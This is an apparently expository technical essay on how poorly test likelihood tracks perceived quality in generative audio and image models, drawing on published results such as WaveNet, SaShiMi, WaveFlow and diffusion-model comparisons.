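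In a one-dimensional version, the data form two equal peaks at −4 and +4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The Gaussian with the highest likelihood is centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 4.1. It puts 37 percent of its output in the gap between −2 and +2, where only about 2 percent of the data lies. A single Gaussian fitted with the reverse divergence instead covers one peak or the other, as *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) illustrates.

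Neural networks are far more flexible than one Gaussian, but they can make the same error. In *Testing machine-learned distributions against Monte Carlo data* (2026), physicists trained a network by maximum likelihood on simulation data with two separate peaks. The network found both peaks but put an artificial bridge of probability between them. An autoregressive audio model can easily represent two peaks in its prediction for one audio sample. But its capacity to model a whole clip is limited, and it might similarly put probability on sounds halfway between "five" and "nine".

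### How probable is a generated clip?

Test NLL measures how probable real recordings are under the model. Discussions of likelihood often confuse this with a separate quantity, how probable the model's own clips are. Under the mixture with 99 percent noise, real speech has an NLL of about 1.9 bits per audio sample, while most of the mixture's own clips have an NLL of about 8. A model that always outputs silence gives its own clips an NLL of zero and every other recording an infinite one. The average NLL of a model's own clips is the model's entropy, which doesn't depend on the real data.

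Even under the true distribution, the most probable clip can be one that nobody would want. For example, a faint hiss might consist of 16,000 independent audio samples, each equal to 0 with probability 1/2, to +1 with probability 1/4 and to −1 with probability 1/4. A zero adds 1 bit of negative log-likelihood and either of the other values adds 2, so an average clip, with half its values at zero, has 24,000 bits, or 1.5 per audio sample. Total silence has only 16,000 bits, which makes it the most probable clip, $2^{8000}$ times as probable as any particular clip with 8,000 zeros. Yet the source would produce silence with a probability of only $2^{-16000}$, because there is one silent clip and vastly more hissing ones. More than 99 percent of clips drawn from the source have between 1.488 and 1.512 bits per audio sample.

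Long sequences from a wide class of sources cluster in this way, with an NLL per value that is almost always close to the entropy rate. Information theorists call the set of such sequences the typical set. Clips with an unusually high probability are therefore atypical, as are clips with an unusually low one. Always picking WaveNet's most probable next value instead of drawing at random tends to produce silence. Even a smaller reduction in randomness can muffle consonants such as "s" and "f", which are a kind of noise.

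In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the most probable images under several image diffusion models. They found blank images, blurry images and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring photographs of faces always raised their probability, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 images, log-likelihood had a 97 percent correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by the size of its PNG file. The set included seven strengths of blur, which probably made the correlation higher than it would be for ordinary photographs, but simpler images clearly got higher probability.

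*What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) explains why we also can't judge a clip's realism by how close its NLL is to the entropy. Realistic clips are nearly always typical, meaning that their NLL is close to the entropy, but so are many unrealistic clips. Under uniform noise over 256 levels, every clip has an NLL of exactly 8 bits per audio sample, so silence is as typical as hiss. Under Gaussian noise, the NLL depends only on a clip's overall volume, so a pure tone at the right volume is also typical.

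Theis argues that both probability and typicality start from the wrong assumption. They describe a clip on the assumption that it came from $P$, when the question is whether it did. He proposes comparing the clip's code length under $P$ with the length of its shortest description:

$$U(x) = -\log_2 P(x) - K(x).$$

$K(x)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs $x$. In the hiss example, silence takes 16,000 bits to encode under $P$, but a very short program can produce it, so $U$ is close to 16,000 and the clip is clearly suspect. A typical hiss takes 24,000 bits, and no program much shorter than that can produce it, so $U$ is close to zero. No program can compute $K$ exactly for every clip, but approximations can help. Theis cites an experiment on detecting images from the wrong dataset, in which subtracting the PNG file size from the NLL removed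 most of the errors made using probability alone.

A stored training clip also gets a low $U$, as it should, because nobody can tell from one realistic clip that the model copied it. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026) notes that when realism means matching a distribution, it is a property of a whole collection of outputs, yet people judge one output at a time. Theis suggests scoring batches instead. Larger batches reveal faults such as endless repetition, which a listener would also notice after hearing many clips in a row and remembering them.

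### Realistic images that PixelCNN++ found improbable

Dalal, Li and Taori (2019), in *Autoregressive Models*, tested whether realistic images get high probability. They used PixelCNN++, which models images autoregressively, much as WaveNet models audio. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and scored images from several other sources. The scores are in bits per dimension (bits per color value), and lower scores mean higher probability.

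| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 test photographs | 2.92 |
| GAN images trained to resemble CIFAR-10 | 6.52 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 2.1 |
| All white | 0.16 |
| All black | 0.008 |

Dalal and colleagues describe the GAN images as visually indistinguishable from real ones, but PixelCNN++ needed over 11,000 more bits to encode each of them. As the GAN trained, its Inception Score rose while the probability of its images stayed about the same.

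The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, since it involved one early GAN, tiny images and the researchers' own judgment of realism. The GAN probably left faint patterns in the pixels that people overlook but to which PixelCNN++ assigns very low probability. In another test that supports this, the researchers changed real handwritten digits with a few optimization steps meant to raise their probability. The score worsened from 0.6 to 7 bits per dimension, while the digits looked the same. The GAN experiment measured the probability of one model's images under another model, so it shows that PixelCNN++'s likelihood is a poor measure of realism, but not whether PixelCNN++ generates good images.

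### Are the constructions too contrived to matter?

A small fault can add audible noise to a model's clips while barely changing its likelihood. Suppose a model is perfect except that it draws one audio sample in a thousand from uniform noise. Every correct level keeps at least 99.9 percent of its proper probability, so the NLL rises by at most 0.0014 bits per audio sample, about one twenty-fourth of the SC09 gap between SaShiMi and WaveNet. Yet each one-second clip would contain about 16 random values, many of them audible as clicks. This fault is plausible because a network with a standard 256-way output always assigns some probability to levels that should have none.

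The constructions prove that a low NLL can't guarantee good clips, but only experiments can show how often trained models have both.

A perfect model would have the best possible NLL and generate perfect clips, but a model must be extremely close to perfect before its NLL guarantees good clips. If a fraction $\delta$ of its clips are of a kind that never occurs in real data, real clips share the remaining probability, and the KL divergence is at least $\log_2\frac{1}{1-\delta}$ bits per clip. To guarantee that fewer than one clip in ten is bad, the divergence must be below 0.15 bits per clip, or about 0.00001 bits per audio sample. The NLL gap between SaShiMi and WaveNet is about 3,600 times this threshold. Nobody could confirm that a model had come this close, because the entropy of the data is unknown.

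The evidence for likelihood is better when the models being compared are similar. Gerhard and colleagues found in 2013 that image models with higher likelihoods were also better at fooling people. Theis and colleagues pointed out that the images were small patches and that all the models were trained by maximum likelihood. They warned that the correlation might disappear with other training objectives or a different set of models. A falling NLL is still a reasonable sign of progress while someone improves one architecture with one training method, but it is much weaker evidence when comparing models trained by different methods.

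### What happens when the training objective changes

Diffusion models are a good test of that warning, because researchers can train them for likelihood or for image quality by changing how much weight each noise level gets in the loss. *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compares EDM, designed for image quality, with VDM, designed for likelihood. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) collects results for many more models, including W-PCDM, a cascaded diffusion model trained separately with each weighting. All the results below are for CIFAR-10, and lower is better in both columns.

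| Model | NLL (bits per dimension) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| EDM | 3.21 | 2.02 |
| VDM | 2.64 | 9.37 |
| EDM followed by VDM, Esfandiari and colleagues | 2.63 | 2.01 |
| W-PCDM, likelihood weighting | 2.35 | 6.23 |
| W-PCDM, quality weighting | 10.31 | 2.42 |
| Shen and colleagues' model | 2.50 | 10.18 |

The quality weighting cuts W-PCDM's FID by more than half, but makes its NLL worse than the 8 bits of a uniform guess. These NLLs are upper bounds, so the true value could be lower. Shen and colleagues also found a milder trade-off in their own method, where adding more noise at the start of the diffusion process improved the NLL and slightly worsened the FID.

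Esfandiari and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the order in which a diffusion model builds an image. At high noise levels the model forms the overall structure, which largely determines how the image looks. It sets the exact pixel values later, at low noise levels, and the likelihood is very sensitive to those values. They therefore ran EDM first and switched to VDM when little noise was left. Without any retraining, the combination matched or slightly beat the better of the two on each measure, so the trade-off is common in practice but not inevitable. A slightly earlier switch lowered the NLL to 2.62 but raised the FID to 2.14.

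Other researchers have changed the objective so that unrealistic output has a direct cost. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, start with a model already trained by maximum likelihood, freeze a copy $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and use the copy to generate images. They then train the original model, $p_\theta$, so that the quantity

$$d_\theta(x) = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

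is high for real images and low for generated ones, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is a GAN's real-or-fake classifier, built from two likelihoods instead of a separate network. Training raises the probability of real images and lowers the probability of the frozen copy's output. After each round, the improved model can become the new frozen copy.

The method lowered EDM's FID on CIFAR-10 from 1.97 to 1.38, while further training with the original objective brought no improvement. It also lowered the FID of an autoregressive image-token model on ImageNet from 4.74 to 1.79 without guidance during generation. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the same objective to diffusion models of text.

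With unlimited capacity, the basic version of this objective has the same optimum as maximum likelihood, the true data distribution. But Zheng and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by a factor $\beta$, typically between 0.01 and 0.1, to keep training stable, and the optimum then becomes

$$p_\theta \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-1/\beta}\;p_{\mathrm{data}}^{\,1/\beta}.$$

The new optimum overshoots the data distribution, assigning far too little probability to images that the frozen copy made too probable. If training reached that optimum, test NLL could get worse even as the images improved. In practice, Zheng and colleagues stop each round early.

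## Which bits of a waveform listeners hear

Much of an image model's likelihood depends on exact pixel values that barely affect how a picture looks, and audio models have the same imbalance. A clip's NLL counts every bit equally, whether it separates "five" from "nine" or one pattern of background hiss from another. Listeners notice the first difference immediately but usually can't hear the second.

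### What people can and can't hear

A loud sound hides quieter sounds that are close to it in pitch and time. This effect, called masking, helps keep MP3 and AAC files small. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) notes that these formats discard detail that people can't perceive.

The discarded detail can make up most of a recording's bits. CD-quality stereo takes 1,411 kilobits per second, and the best model that Long and colleagues trained on commercial music compresses this losslessly to about 760. An MP3 at 256 kilobits per second sounds the same as the CD to most people. So about two thirds of the bits in the lossless version describe detail that the MP3 encoder discards, and a model's NLL includes all of them.

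Hearing is also fairly insensitive to phase, the point a vibration has reached in its cycle at a given moment. Multiplying a waveform by −1 shifts every frequency by half a cycle and changes every nonzero number in the clip, but the clip sounds the same. Shifting only some of the harmonics in a steady note can change the waveform's shape a lot while changing the sound only slightly. If a phase could be anywhere in the cycle, specifying it to within 1/256 of a cycle takes 8 bits, whether or not anyone can hear the difference.

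Some phase changes are easy to hear, though. A single click and a second of steady hiss can contain the same frequencies at the same strengths and differ only in phase.

*WaveGlow* (Prenger, Valle and Catanzaro, 2018) reports a listening test that gives indirect evidence about phase. The test included the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which starts from a spectrogram with no phase information and estimates phases that fit it. Listeners rated the resulting speech 3.82 out of 5 for pleasantness, compared with 3.89 for a WaveNet and 4.27 for real recordings. Griffin-Lim came close to WaveNet even though it isn't designed to recover the original waveform. The comparison was slightly uneven, because Griffin-Lim received a full spectrogram and WaveNet a reduced one. Griffin-Lim's lower score than real speech also suggests that listeners can hear badly estimated phases.

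Listeners are very sensitive to some other details that take few bits to encode. High frequencies in speech and music usually have small amplitudes, but Dieleman, van den Oord and Simonyan (2018) point out in *The challenge of realistic music generation* that listeners find spurious or missing high frequencies very disturbing, whereas viewers tolerate similar noise in images. NLL can therefore give a lot of weight to an inaudible error and very little to an obvious one.

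### The cost of hiss and the cost of a word

Every recording contains some noise from the room, the microphone and the electronics. If this noise is random with a standard deviation of one quantization level, encoding it takes about 2.1 bits per audio sample, or 34,000 bits per second at 16 kHz. That is more than SaShiMi needs for an entire one-second spoken digit. Doubling the amplitude of the noise adds about one bit per audio sample. No model can avoid using these bits, because the noise is unpredictable.

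Finer quantization records more of this noise. Long and colleagues note that equipment would need a dynamic range of about 144 decibels to fill all 24 bits of a professional recording with signal rather than noise.

This cost cancels when we compare two models on the same recordings, but the models can still differ in how well they match the hiss's loudness. If the real hiss is Gaussian and a model expects it to be $r$ times as loud, the extra cost per audio sample is

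$$\log_2 r + \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\left(\frac{1}{r^2}-1\right).$$

For $r = 1.18$, this is about 0.035 bits, as large as the whole SC09 gap between WaveNet and SaShiMi. An 18 percent error in amplitude is only 1.4 decibels, which few people would notice in faint background hiss. (The formula assumes that the hiss spans several quantization levels.)

Specifying one of ten equally likely spoken digits takes $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, while encoding the whole clip with SaShiMi takes about 30,000 bits. The digit's identity, which listeners care about most, therefore accounts for about one bit in 9,000.

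This only illustrates scale and doesn't measure how much a model's NLL rises when the model fails to form words. A network that can't form a convincing "seven" probably also mispredicts the word's vowels and the transitions between its sounds, and those errors can add up over thousands of audio samples.

Still, a model that generates incoherent speech could in principle have only a slightly higher NLL. A model that captured the sound of each digit perfectly but picked a new digit at random every tenth of a second would generate jumbled fragments. On real recordings, it would give the correct digit a probability of one tenth at each choice, so the ten choices in a one-second clip would add at most 33 bits to the clip's NLL. That is 0.002 bits per audio sample, about one sixteenth of the gap between WaveNet and SaShiMi.

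### The YouTubeMix listening test

Goel and colleagues provide the best direct evidence on what listeners notice in raw-audio piano models. They trained SampleRNN, WaveNet and SaShiMi on YouTubeMix, measured test NLL, and asked people to rate generated clips for fidelity and musicality.

| | Test NLL (bits) | Fidelity (1–5) | Musicality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SampleRNN | 1.723 | 2.98 ± 0.08 | 1.82 ± 0.08 |
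| WaveNet | 1.449 | 2.91 ± 0.08 | 2.71 ± 0.08 |
| SaShiMi | 1.294 | 2.84 ± 0.09 | 3.11 ± 0.09 |
| Real recordings | – | 3.76 ± 0.08 | 4.59 ± 0.07 |

Musicality improved as NLL fell, but fidelity if anything got slightly worse. SaShiMi needs almost 7,000 fewer bits than SampleRNN to encode each second of real piano music, but its clips sounded no cleaner.

Goel and colleagues don't say whether the ± values are standard errors or 95 percent confidence intervals. The differences in musicality are clear either way. The 0.14 difference in fidelity between SampleRNN and SaShiMi could easily be due to chance if the values are standard errors, and is borderline if they are confidence intervals, so it is safest to treat the three models as equal in fidelity.

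The researchers generated 1,024 16-second clips from each model, twice as long as the chunks used to train SaShiMi. They drew every audio sample directly from the model's predicted distribution, with no adjustment to reduce randomness. They then went through the clips in order, rejecting any that sounded like noise or were silent for more than half their length, until they had 30 per model.

The researchers recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had the site's "Master" qualification and an approval rate above 98 percent. Each rater heard a batch of clips in random order, with one clip from each model and one additional clip, and could replay them and change the scores while comparing. In 25 of the 30 batches, the additional clip was a real recording. In the other five, it was a check on the raters. Four of these check clips were mostly noise, and one varied in quality and wasn't musical.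 The researchers discarded all answers from anyone who rated these clips too highly. Twenty people rated each batch, so each model received up to 600 ratings on each scale.

The hand selection makes the fidelity results harder to interpret because it removed the noisiest clips, which would have had the lowest fidelity. If one model produced many more noisy clips than another, the ratings wouldn't show the difference, and the published protocol doesn't say how many clips were rejected for each model. The test therefore compares only the models' acceptable clips, which may differ in quality from a typical clip.

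### Why musicality followed NLL and fidelity didn't

One likely reason is that all three models had already learned most of what determines fidelity. The sound of a piano note depends on patterns that repeat every few milliseconds, which even a model with a short memory can learn. All three models also produce 8-bit audio at 16 kHz, which puts the same limit on their fidelity. Real recordings scored only 3.76 for fidelity, less than one point above any model, but they scored about 1.5 points above the best model for musicality, so the models had more room to improve on musicality.

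The models also differ greatly in how much past audio they can learn from. SampleRNN's training propagated errors back through 1,024 audio samples, or 64 milliseconds. WaveNet based each prediction on about a quarter of a second of audio, and SaShiMi trained on 8-second clips. A longer context should help a model predict which note comes next and keep the music it generates consistent. It could therefore improve both NLL and musicality while doing little to make the sound cleaner.

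If this is right, musicality followed NLL in this test because context length affected both. A model could also lower its NLL by predicting hiss better, which would not improve its music. With only three models, a matching order is weak evidence, because two unrelated measures would rank them the same way one time in six.

Goel and colleagues trained a small, two-layer SaShiMi that could help to separate these explanations, because its NLL on YouTubeMix, 1.446 bits, is almost the same as WaveNet's 1.449. The listening test didn't include this model, but if listeners found its clips more musical than WaveNet's, context length would matter beyond its effect on the NLL.

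HarmonicRNN offers a hint that a model with worse NLL can sound more musical. Although it trained on full minutes of YouTubeMix, its NLL is slightly worse than SaShiMi's (1.324 against 1.294). Szewczyk and colleagues published eight one-minute clips, which they say they didn't select for quality, and judged them to compare favorably with SaShiMi's published clips. This is very weak evidence, because the developers were judging only eight of their own clips and didn't run a listening test.

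### Local detail and long-range structure

Dieleman and colleagues argue that autoregressive waveform models are strongly biased toward local structure. They trained a simple network to predict piano waveforms from increasingly long stretches of past audio. As the stretches grew, its NLL improved quickly at first and then leveled off. The most recent samples provide most of the information about the next one, so a model can score well without learning much about melody or rhythm.

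They also found that using more than 8 bits per audio sample made the bias much worse. This fits the hiss example, since finer quantization adds bits of local detail but no music.

Extending a model's context takes more memory, because the model has to train on excerpts at least as long as the context. Dieleman and colleagues reduced the memory needed by splitting the task into levels. They trained an encoder to turn the waveform into a sequence of codes that is 8 times shorter, with 256 possible values per code, and a WaveNet-like decoder to turn the codes back into sound. They then trained another autoregressive model on the codes. Because each code covers 8 audio samples, that model's context could span 8 times as much audio. A second layer of codes on top of the first extended this by another factor of 8.

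These models trained on 413 hours of solo piano recordings. In an informal blind test, 28 people rated each model on both scales after listening to four of its clips. The ± values are standard errors.

| Model | Context | Fidelity | Musicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large WaveNet | 0.4 s | 3.82 ± 0.18 | 2.43 ± 0.14 |
| Very large WaveNet | 0.8 s | 3.82 ± 0.20 | 2.89 ± 0.17 |
| WaveNet with narrower layers | 3.1 s | 2.43 ± 0.17 | 1.71 ± 0.18 |
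| One layer of codes, 8 times shorter | 3.1 s | 3.79 ± 0.16 | 3.04 ± 0.16 |
| One layer of codes, 64 times shorter | 24.6 s | 3.54 ± 0.18 | 3.07 ± 0.17 |
| Two layers of codes, first version | 24.6 s | 3.71 ± 0.18 | 4.04 ± 0.14 |
| Two layers of codes, second version | 24.6 s | 3.93 ± 0.18 | 3.46 ± 0.15 |

The two versions in the last rows differ in how the upper encoder chooses its codes. The first picks the closest match from a learned list, and the second picks the position of the encoder's largest output.

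Dieleman and colleagues conclude that modeling large-scale structure reduces fidelity somewhat. They heard this loss themselves in the models with two layers of codes, but the ratings don't clearly show it. Apart from the WaveNet with narrower layers, all the fidelity scores lie between 3.54 and 3.93, and their standard errors are nearly 0.2. The researchers advise caution because the test was small and people may have understood "fidelity" and "musicality" differently.

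The narrower WaveNet is the clearest evidence that limited capacity matters. The researchers cut the width of its layers from 512 to 192 to fit a 3-second context into memory. Its output still sounded like a piano but scored worst on both scales, so a longer context evidently doesn't help if the network is too small to use it.

The musicality ratings improved much more than the fidelity ratings changed. The first version with two layers of codes scored 1.6 points above the large WaveNet and had a context 64 times as long. The longer context can't explain the whole gain, because the model with a single layer of codes that were 64 times shorter had the same 24.6 seconds of context and scored a full point lower than the two-layer version.

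These experiments also show how few bits can describe the music itself. A sequence of codes 64 times shorter than the waveform, at 8 bits per code, uses at most 2,000 bits per second, whereas the large WaveNet's NLL was about 1.66 bits per audio sample, or 26,600 bits per second. Dieleman and colleagues found the sound decoded from these codes surprisingly good. The decoder has to generate the remaining detail, and listeners seem to accept many different versions of it.

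In two other comparisons, the version with the better NLL sounded worse. One encoder received each amplitude as a number and another received it as one of 256 categories. The category version lowered the decoder's NLL by about 0.075 bits per audio sample, but the number version gave better-sounding reconstructions. The category version also stopped using some of its codes, which may explain part of the difference. In training the second layer of codes, giving the decoder 128 earlier codes instead of 64 improved its NLL from 4.247 to 4.143 nats per code but seemed to make the reconstructed music less recognizable.

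*Jukebox* (2020) later took the layered approach further, generating music that stayed coherent for several minutes.

### When the large-scale structure is supplied

Likelihood and listeners' ratings are more likely to agree for vocoders, because the spectrogram gives a vocoder most of the large-scale structure. In the *WaveFlow* experiments, the spectrogram gives the energy in 80 frequency bands 86 times per second. This shows which sounds the speaker made, when, and at roughly what pitch. The vocoder has to fill in the fine detail of the waveform. Autoregressive models are good at this, and listeners hear mistakes in it as noise or a rough voice.

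*WaveFlow* compares several vocoders on 24 hours of speech from one woman. WaveFlow and WaveGlow both turn random noise into a waveform through a series of reversible steps. WaveGlow produces all audio samples in parallel, while WaveFlow arranges them in a grid and generates one row at a time. The table lists the models from lowest to highest log-likelihood. Higher is better, and the ± values are 95 percent confidence intervals.

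| Model | Layer width | Log-likelihood | MOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveGlow | 64 | 4.804 | 2.17 ± 0.13 |
| WaveGlow | 128 | 4.927 | 2.97 ± 0.15 |
| WaveFlow, 8 rows | 64 | 4.935 | 4.26 ± 0.12 |
| WaveFlow, 16 rows | 64 | 4.954 | 4.32 ± 0.08 |
| WaveFlow, 16 rows | 96 | 5.007 | 4.34 ± 0.13 |
| WaveGlow | 256 | 5.018 | 4.34 ± 0.11 |
| WaveGlow | 512 | 5.026 | 4.32 ± 0.12 |
| WaveFlow, 16 rows | 128 | 5.028 | 4.38 ± 0.09 |
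| WaveNet | 128 | 5.059 | 4.43 ± 0.14 |
| WaveFlow, 16 rows | 256 | 5.101 | 4.43 ± 0.10 |

Ranking the models by likelihood gives nearly the same order as ranking them by listener rating, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. *WaveFlow* suggests that researchers could use likelihood to choose between models. This is reasonable for checking whether a vocoder is large enough, but eight of the ten models have ratings between 4.26 and 4.43, with overlapping confidence intervals. Listeners couldn't reliably distinguish WaveNet from the large WaveFlow, even though the large WaveFlow had a clearly higher likelihood.

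Likelihood also barely reflected the most audible difference between neighboring rows. WaveGlow with a width of 128 and the smallest WaveFlow differ by only 0.008 in log-likelihood, but by 1.29 points in MOS. One possible cause is that WaveGlow can add constant-frequency noise, which is easy to hear even when faint.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. The researchers measured all the likelihoods after one million training steps, but trained the small models for up to three million before the listening test. They also reduced the randomness of WaveGlow's input noise when generating speech, but not WaveFlow's, so listeners heard WaveGlow output from a somewhat different distribution than the one whose likelihood they had measured.

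In Prenger and colleagues' own listening test, WaveGlow scored slightly higher than WaveNet, with a MOS of 3.961 ± 0.134 against 3.885 ± 0.124, although *WaveFlow* reports a lower likelihood for WaveGlow. The likelihood gap is large only for small versions of WaveGlow. The two largest versions are just 0.041 and 0.033 below WaveNet, and *WaveFlow*'s listeners also rated them close to it. The two groups used different WaveNets, so a small reversal between nearly equal models isn't surprising. WaveGlow needed far more parameters to come this close to WaveNet, with 268 million in its largest version compared with under 5 million for WaveNet.

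*Efficient Neural Audio Synthesis* (Kalchbrenner, Elsen et al., 2018) reports NLL and listener ratings for WaveRNN, a recurrent model of 16-bit speech. WaveRNN receives linguistic features and a predicted pitch, which supply the words and intonation as a spectrogram would. Each model has a MOS, and listeners also compared some models directly with a WaveRNN of 896 units, on a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better).

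| Model | NLL | MOS | Direct comparison with WaveRNN-896 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet | 5.29 | 4.51 ± 0.08 | 0.02 ± 0.08 |
| WaveRNN-2048 | 5.33 | 4.46 ± 0.07 | – |
| WaveRNN-896 | 5.42 | 4.37 ± 0.07 | – |
| Sparse WaveRNN, 2,048 units | 5.42 | 4.48 ± 0.07 | −0.14 ± 0.08 |
| Sparse WaveRNN for phones | 5.52 | 4.33 ± 0.08 | −0.40 ± 0.09 |
| Subscale WaveRNN, 16 at a time | 5.52 | 4.30 ± 0.08 | −0.03 ± 0.05 |
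| WaveRNN-384 | 5.56 | 4.23 ± 0.09 | – |
| WaveRNN-224 | 5.67 | 3.73 ± 0.09 | – |

Among the ordinary WaveRNNs, every increase in size improved both NLL and MOS, but the agreement is weaker when the designs differ. The sparse versions have most of their weights set to zero, and the subscale version generates 16 audio samples at a time. The phone version and the subscale version have the same NLL and almost the same MOS. But when listeners compared each directly with WaveRNN-896, they rated the phone version clearly worse and the subscale version about equal.

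The ratings aren't always consistent with each other either. The sparse model with 2,048 units has a higher MOS than WaveRNN-896, but listeners preferred WaveRNN-896 in the direct comparison. Some mismatches between likelihood and listener ratings may therefore come from the listening test.

*FloWaveNet* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) provides the third set of results, using the same recordings as the other two vocoder papers. FloWaveNet, a parallel model similar to WaveGlow, had a lower log-likelihood than two WaveNets (4.546, compared with 4.653 and 4.655) and a lower MOS (3.95, compared with 4.46 and 4.30). The WaveNet with the lower likelihood had the higher MOS, but the likelihoods differ by only 0.002 and the confidence intervals of the ratings overlap.

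Kim and colleagues also found a clear disagreement when they changed the training objective. They trained a fast, parallel model to imitate a WaveNet by minimizing the KL divergence from the fast model to WaveNet, by matching the spectrograms of real speech, or by doing both. This divergence is the reverse of the one that test NLL measures. Minimizing it alone gave the lowest divergence, 0.040, but the speech was quiet and distorted. Matching spectrograms alone gave a divergence of 1.378 and noisy speech. The combination sounded the most realistic, although its divergence of 0.134 was more than three times the lowest.

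## Predicting real audio versus generating new audio

Test NLL comes from teacher forcing, in which the model predicts from real audio, while clips come from free-running generation, in which it predicts from its own output. The avoidable part of the NLL is a sum over steps,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

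where $x_{<t}$ is the context, meaning all the audio samples before step $t$. The contexts in this sum all come from real recordings. If a context never occurs in real audio, the model's prediction there has no effect on the NLL, however bad it is. But the model may well reach such a context while generating, and then a listener hears the result.

### How an error spreads

Suppose a model is generating the vowel in "five" and draws a value far from the smooth curve of the waveform. One stray value is only a click, but it's now part of the context. The training recordings contain few clicks like it, so the next prediction is likely to be worse than usual, which makes a second stray value more likely. After enough of these, the recent context resembles noise more than speech, so the model generates more noise.

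Generated clips can also fail in less obvious ways. Silence in a recording is usually followed by more silence, so a model that starts generating silence may continue to do so. A model may also produce babble, in which each sound follows plausibly from the last but the sounds never form a word.

*Non-parallel Voice Conversion System with WaveNet Vocoder and Collapsed Speech Suppression* (2020) counts failures in speech that a WaveNet generated from acoustic features. Of 560 utterances, 46 contained stretches resembling white noise and 276 contained short impulses. The labels depended on waveform shape, so some of the impulses may have been inaudible. The counts also don't isolate the effect of the model's own errors, because the paper lists too little training data and artificial input features as other possible causes.

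### One chance in 10,000

A simple calculation shows how a rare error adds up. Assume that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving realistic audio at each step, that this chance is the same at every step whatever came before, and that the model never recovers. The share of one-second clips that stay realistic throughout is

$$0.9999^{16{,}000}\approx 0.20.$$

Four clips in five go wrong. Of 16-second piano clips, with 256,000 steps each, practically none would survive.

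If the model is otherwise perfect, this fault raises its NLL by $-\log_2 0.9999$, or 0.00014 bits per audio sample. The NLL gap between WaveNet and SaShiMi on the spoken digits is about 240 times larger.

The amount of bad audio depends heavily on the assumption that the model never recovers. Without recovery, about half of the audio in one-second clips is bad. If a model that has left realistic audio instead has a 1 in 100 chance of returning at each step, it still leaves as often, but each excursion lasts about 100 audio samples, or 6 milliseconds, and only about 1 percent of the generated audio is bad. Both models have exactly the same NLL because the test recordings never contain the contexts in which a model would need to recover.

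Real models are messier than this. The chance of an error varies with the sound, and "realistic" has no sharp boundary.

### A stable model and an unstable one with the same NLL

Goel and colleagues found a particularly clear case of good prediction without usable generation while developing SaShiMi. Its state-space layers, called S4, keep a list of numbers, the state $h$, and update it at each audio sample:

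$$h_k=\bar{A}h_{k-1}+\bar{B}x_k.$$

An input from 16,000 steps ago has been multiplied by the matrix $\bar{A}$ 16,000 times. The matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the state along particular directions. Over 16,000 steps, a factor of 0.999 shrinks an input to about a ten-millionth of its size, while a factor of 1.001 makes it about 9 million times larger. To keep the state from growing without bound, no eigenvalue may have a magnitude above 1.

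S4 computes $\bar{A}$ from another matrix, $A$, and the condition holds if every eigenvalue of $A$ has a negative real part. In the original version, $A$ was $\Lambda+pq^*$, a diagonal matrix plus a product of two vectors, which makes its eigenvalues hard to control. After training, they generally violated the condition. The problem didn't show up during training because S4 then runs as a convolution, which its algorithm computes without the repeated multiplication by $\bar{A}$ that generation requires.

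Goel and colleagues changed the formula to $\Lambda-pp^*$. The subtracted term can only add damping, so the matrix is stable as long as the diagonal entries of $\Lambda$ have negative real parts. They compared the versions in a small, two-layer SaShiMi trained on YouTubeMix.

| Matrix $A$ | NLL (bits) | Stable during generation |
|---|---|---|
| Original form, frozen at its starting values | 1.445 | Yes |
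| Original form, learned | 1.420 | No |
| New form, learned | 1.419 | Yes |

The two learned versions differ by 0.001 bits, but only one can generate stably. Choosing between the first two rows by NLL would select the unstable model.

This instability has a different cause from the spreading errors described above. The state would also grow without bound if the recurrence ran on real audio, so computing the NLL one step at a time would have exposed the problem. Goel and colleagues instead computed it on whole chunks, as they did in training.

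### Decoding choices

Even with a stable model, the generated clips depend on the decoding method, which is how the program picks each value from the predicted probabilities. Several common methods change these probabilities before drawing a value.

Temperature raises each probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$p_\tau(v)=\frac{p(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{v'}p(v')^{1/\tau}}.$$

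At $\tau=1$, the probabilities stay the same. At $\tau=0.5$, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.988 and 0.012, so lower temperatures make likely values even more likely.

Truncation removes unlikely values altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable values, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues introduced typical sampling in *Locally Typical Sampling*. It keeps the values whose negative log-probability is closest to the entropy of the prediction, so it can drop values that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable.

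Guidance applies to models that receive a condition $c$, such as a text description. The program computes predictions with and without the condition and exaggerates the difference:

$$\log p_w(v)=\log p(v)+w\,\big[\log p(v\mid c)-\log p(v)\big]+\text{constant}.$$

A guidance weight $w$ above 1 makes the output follow the condition more closely but usually reduces variety. The digit and piano models in this comparison receive no condition, so guidance doesn't apply to them.

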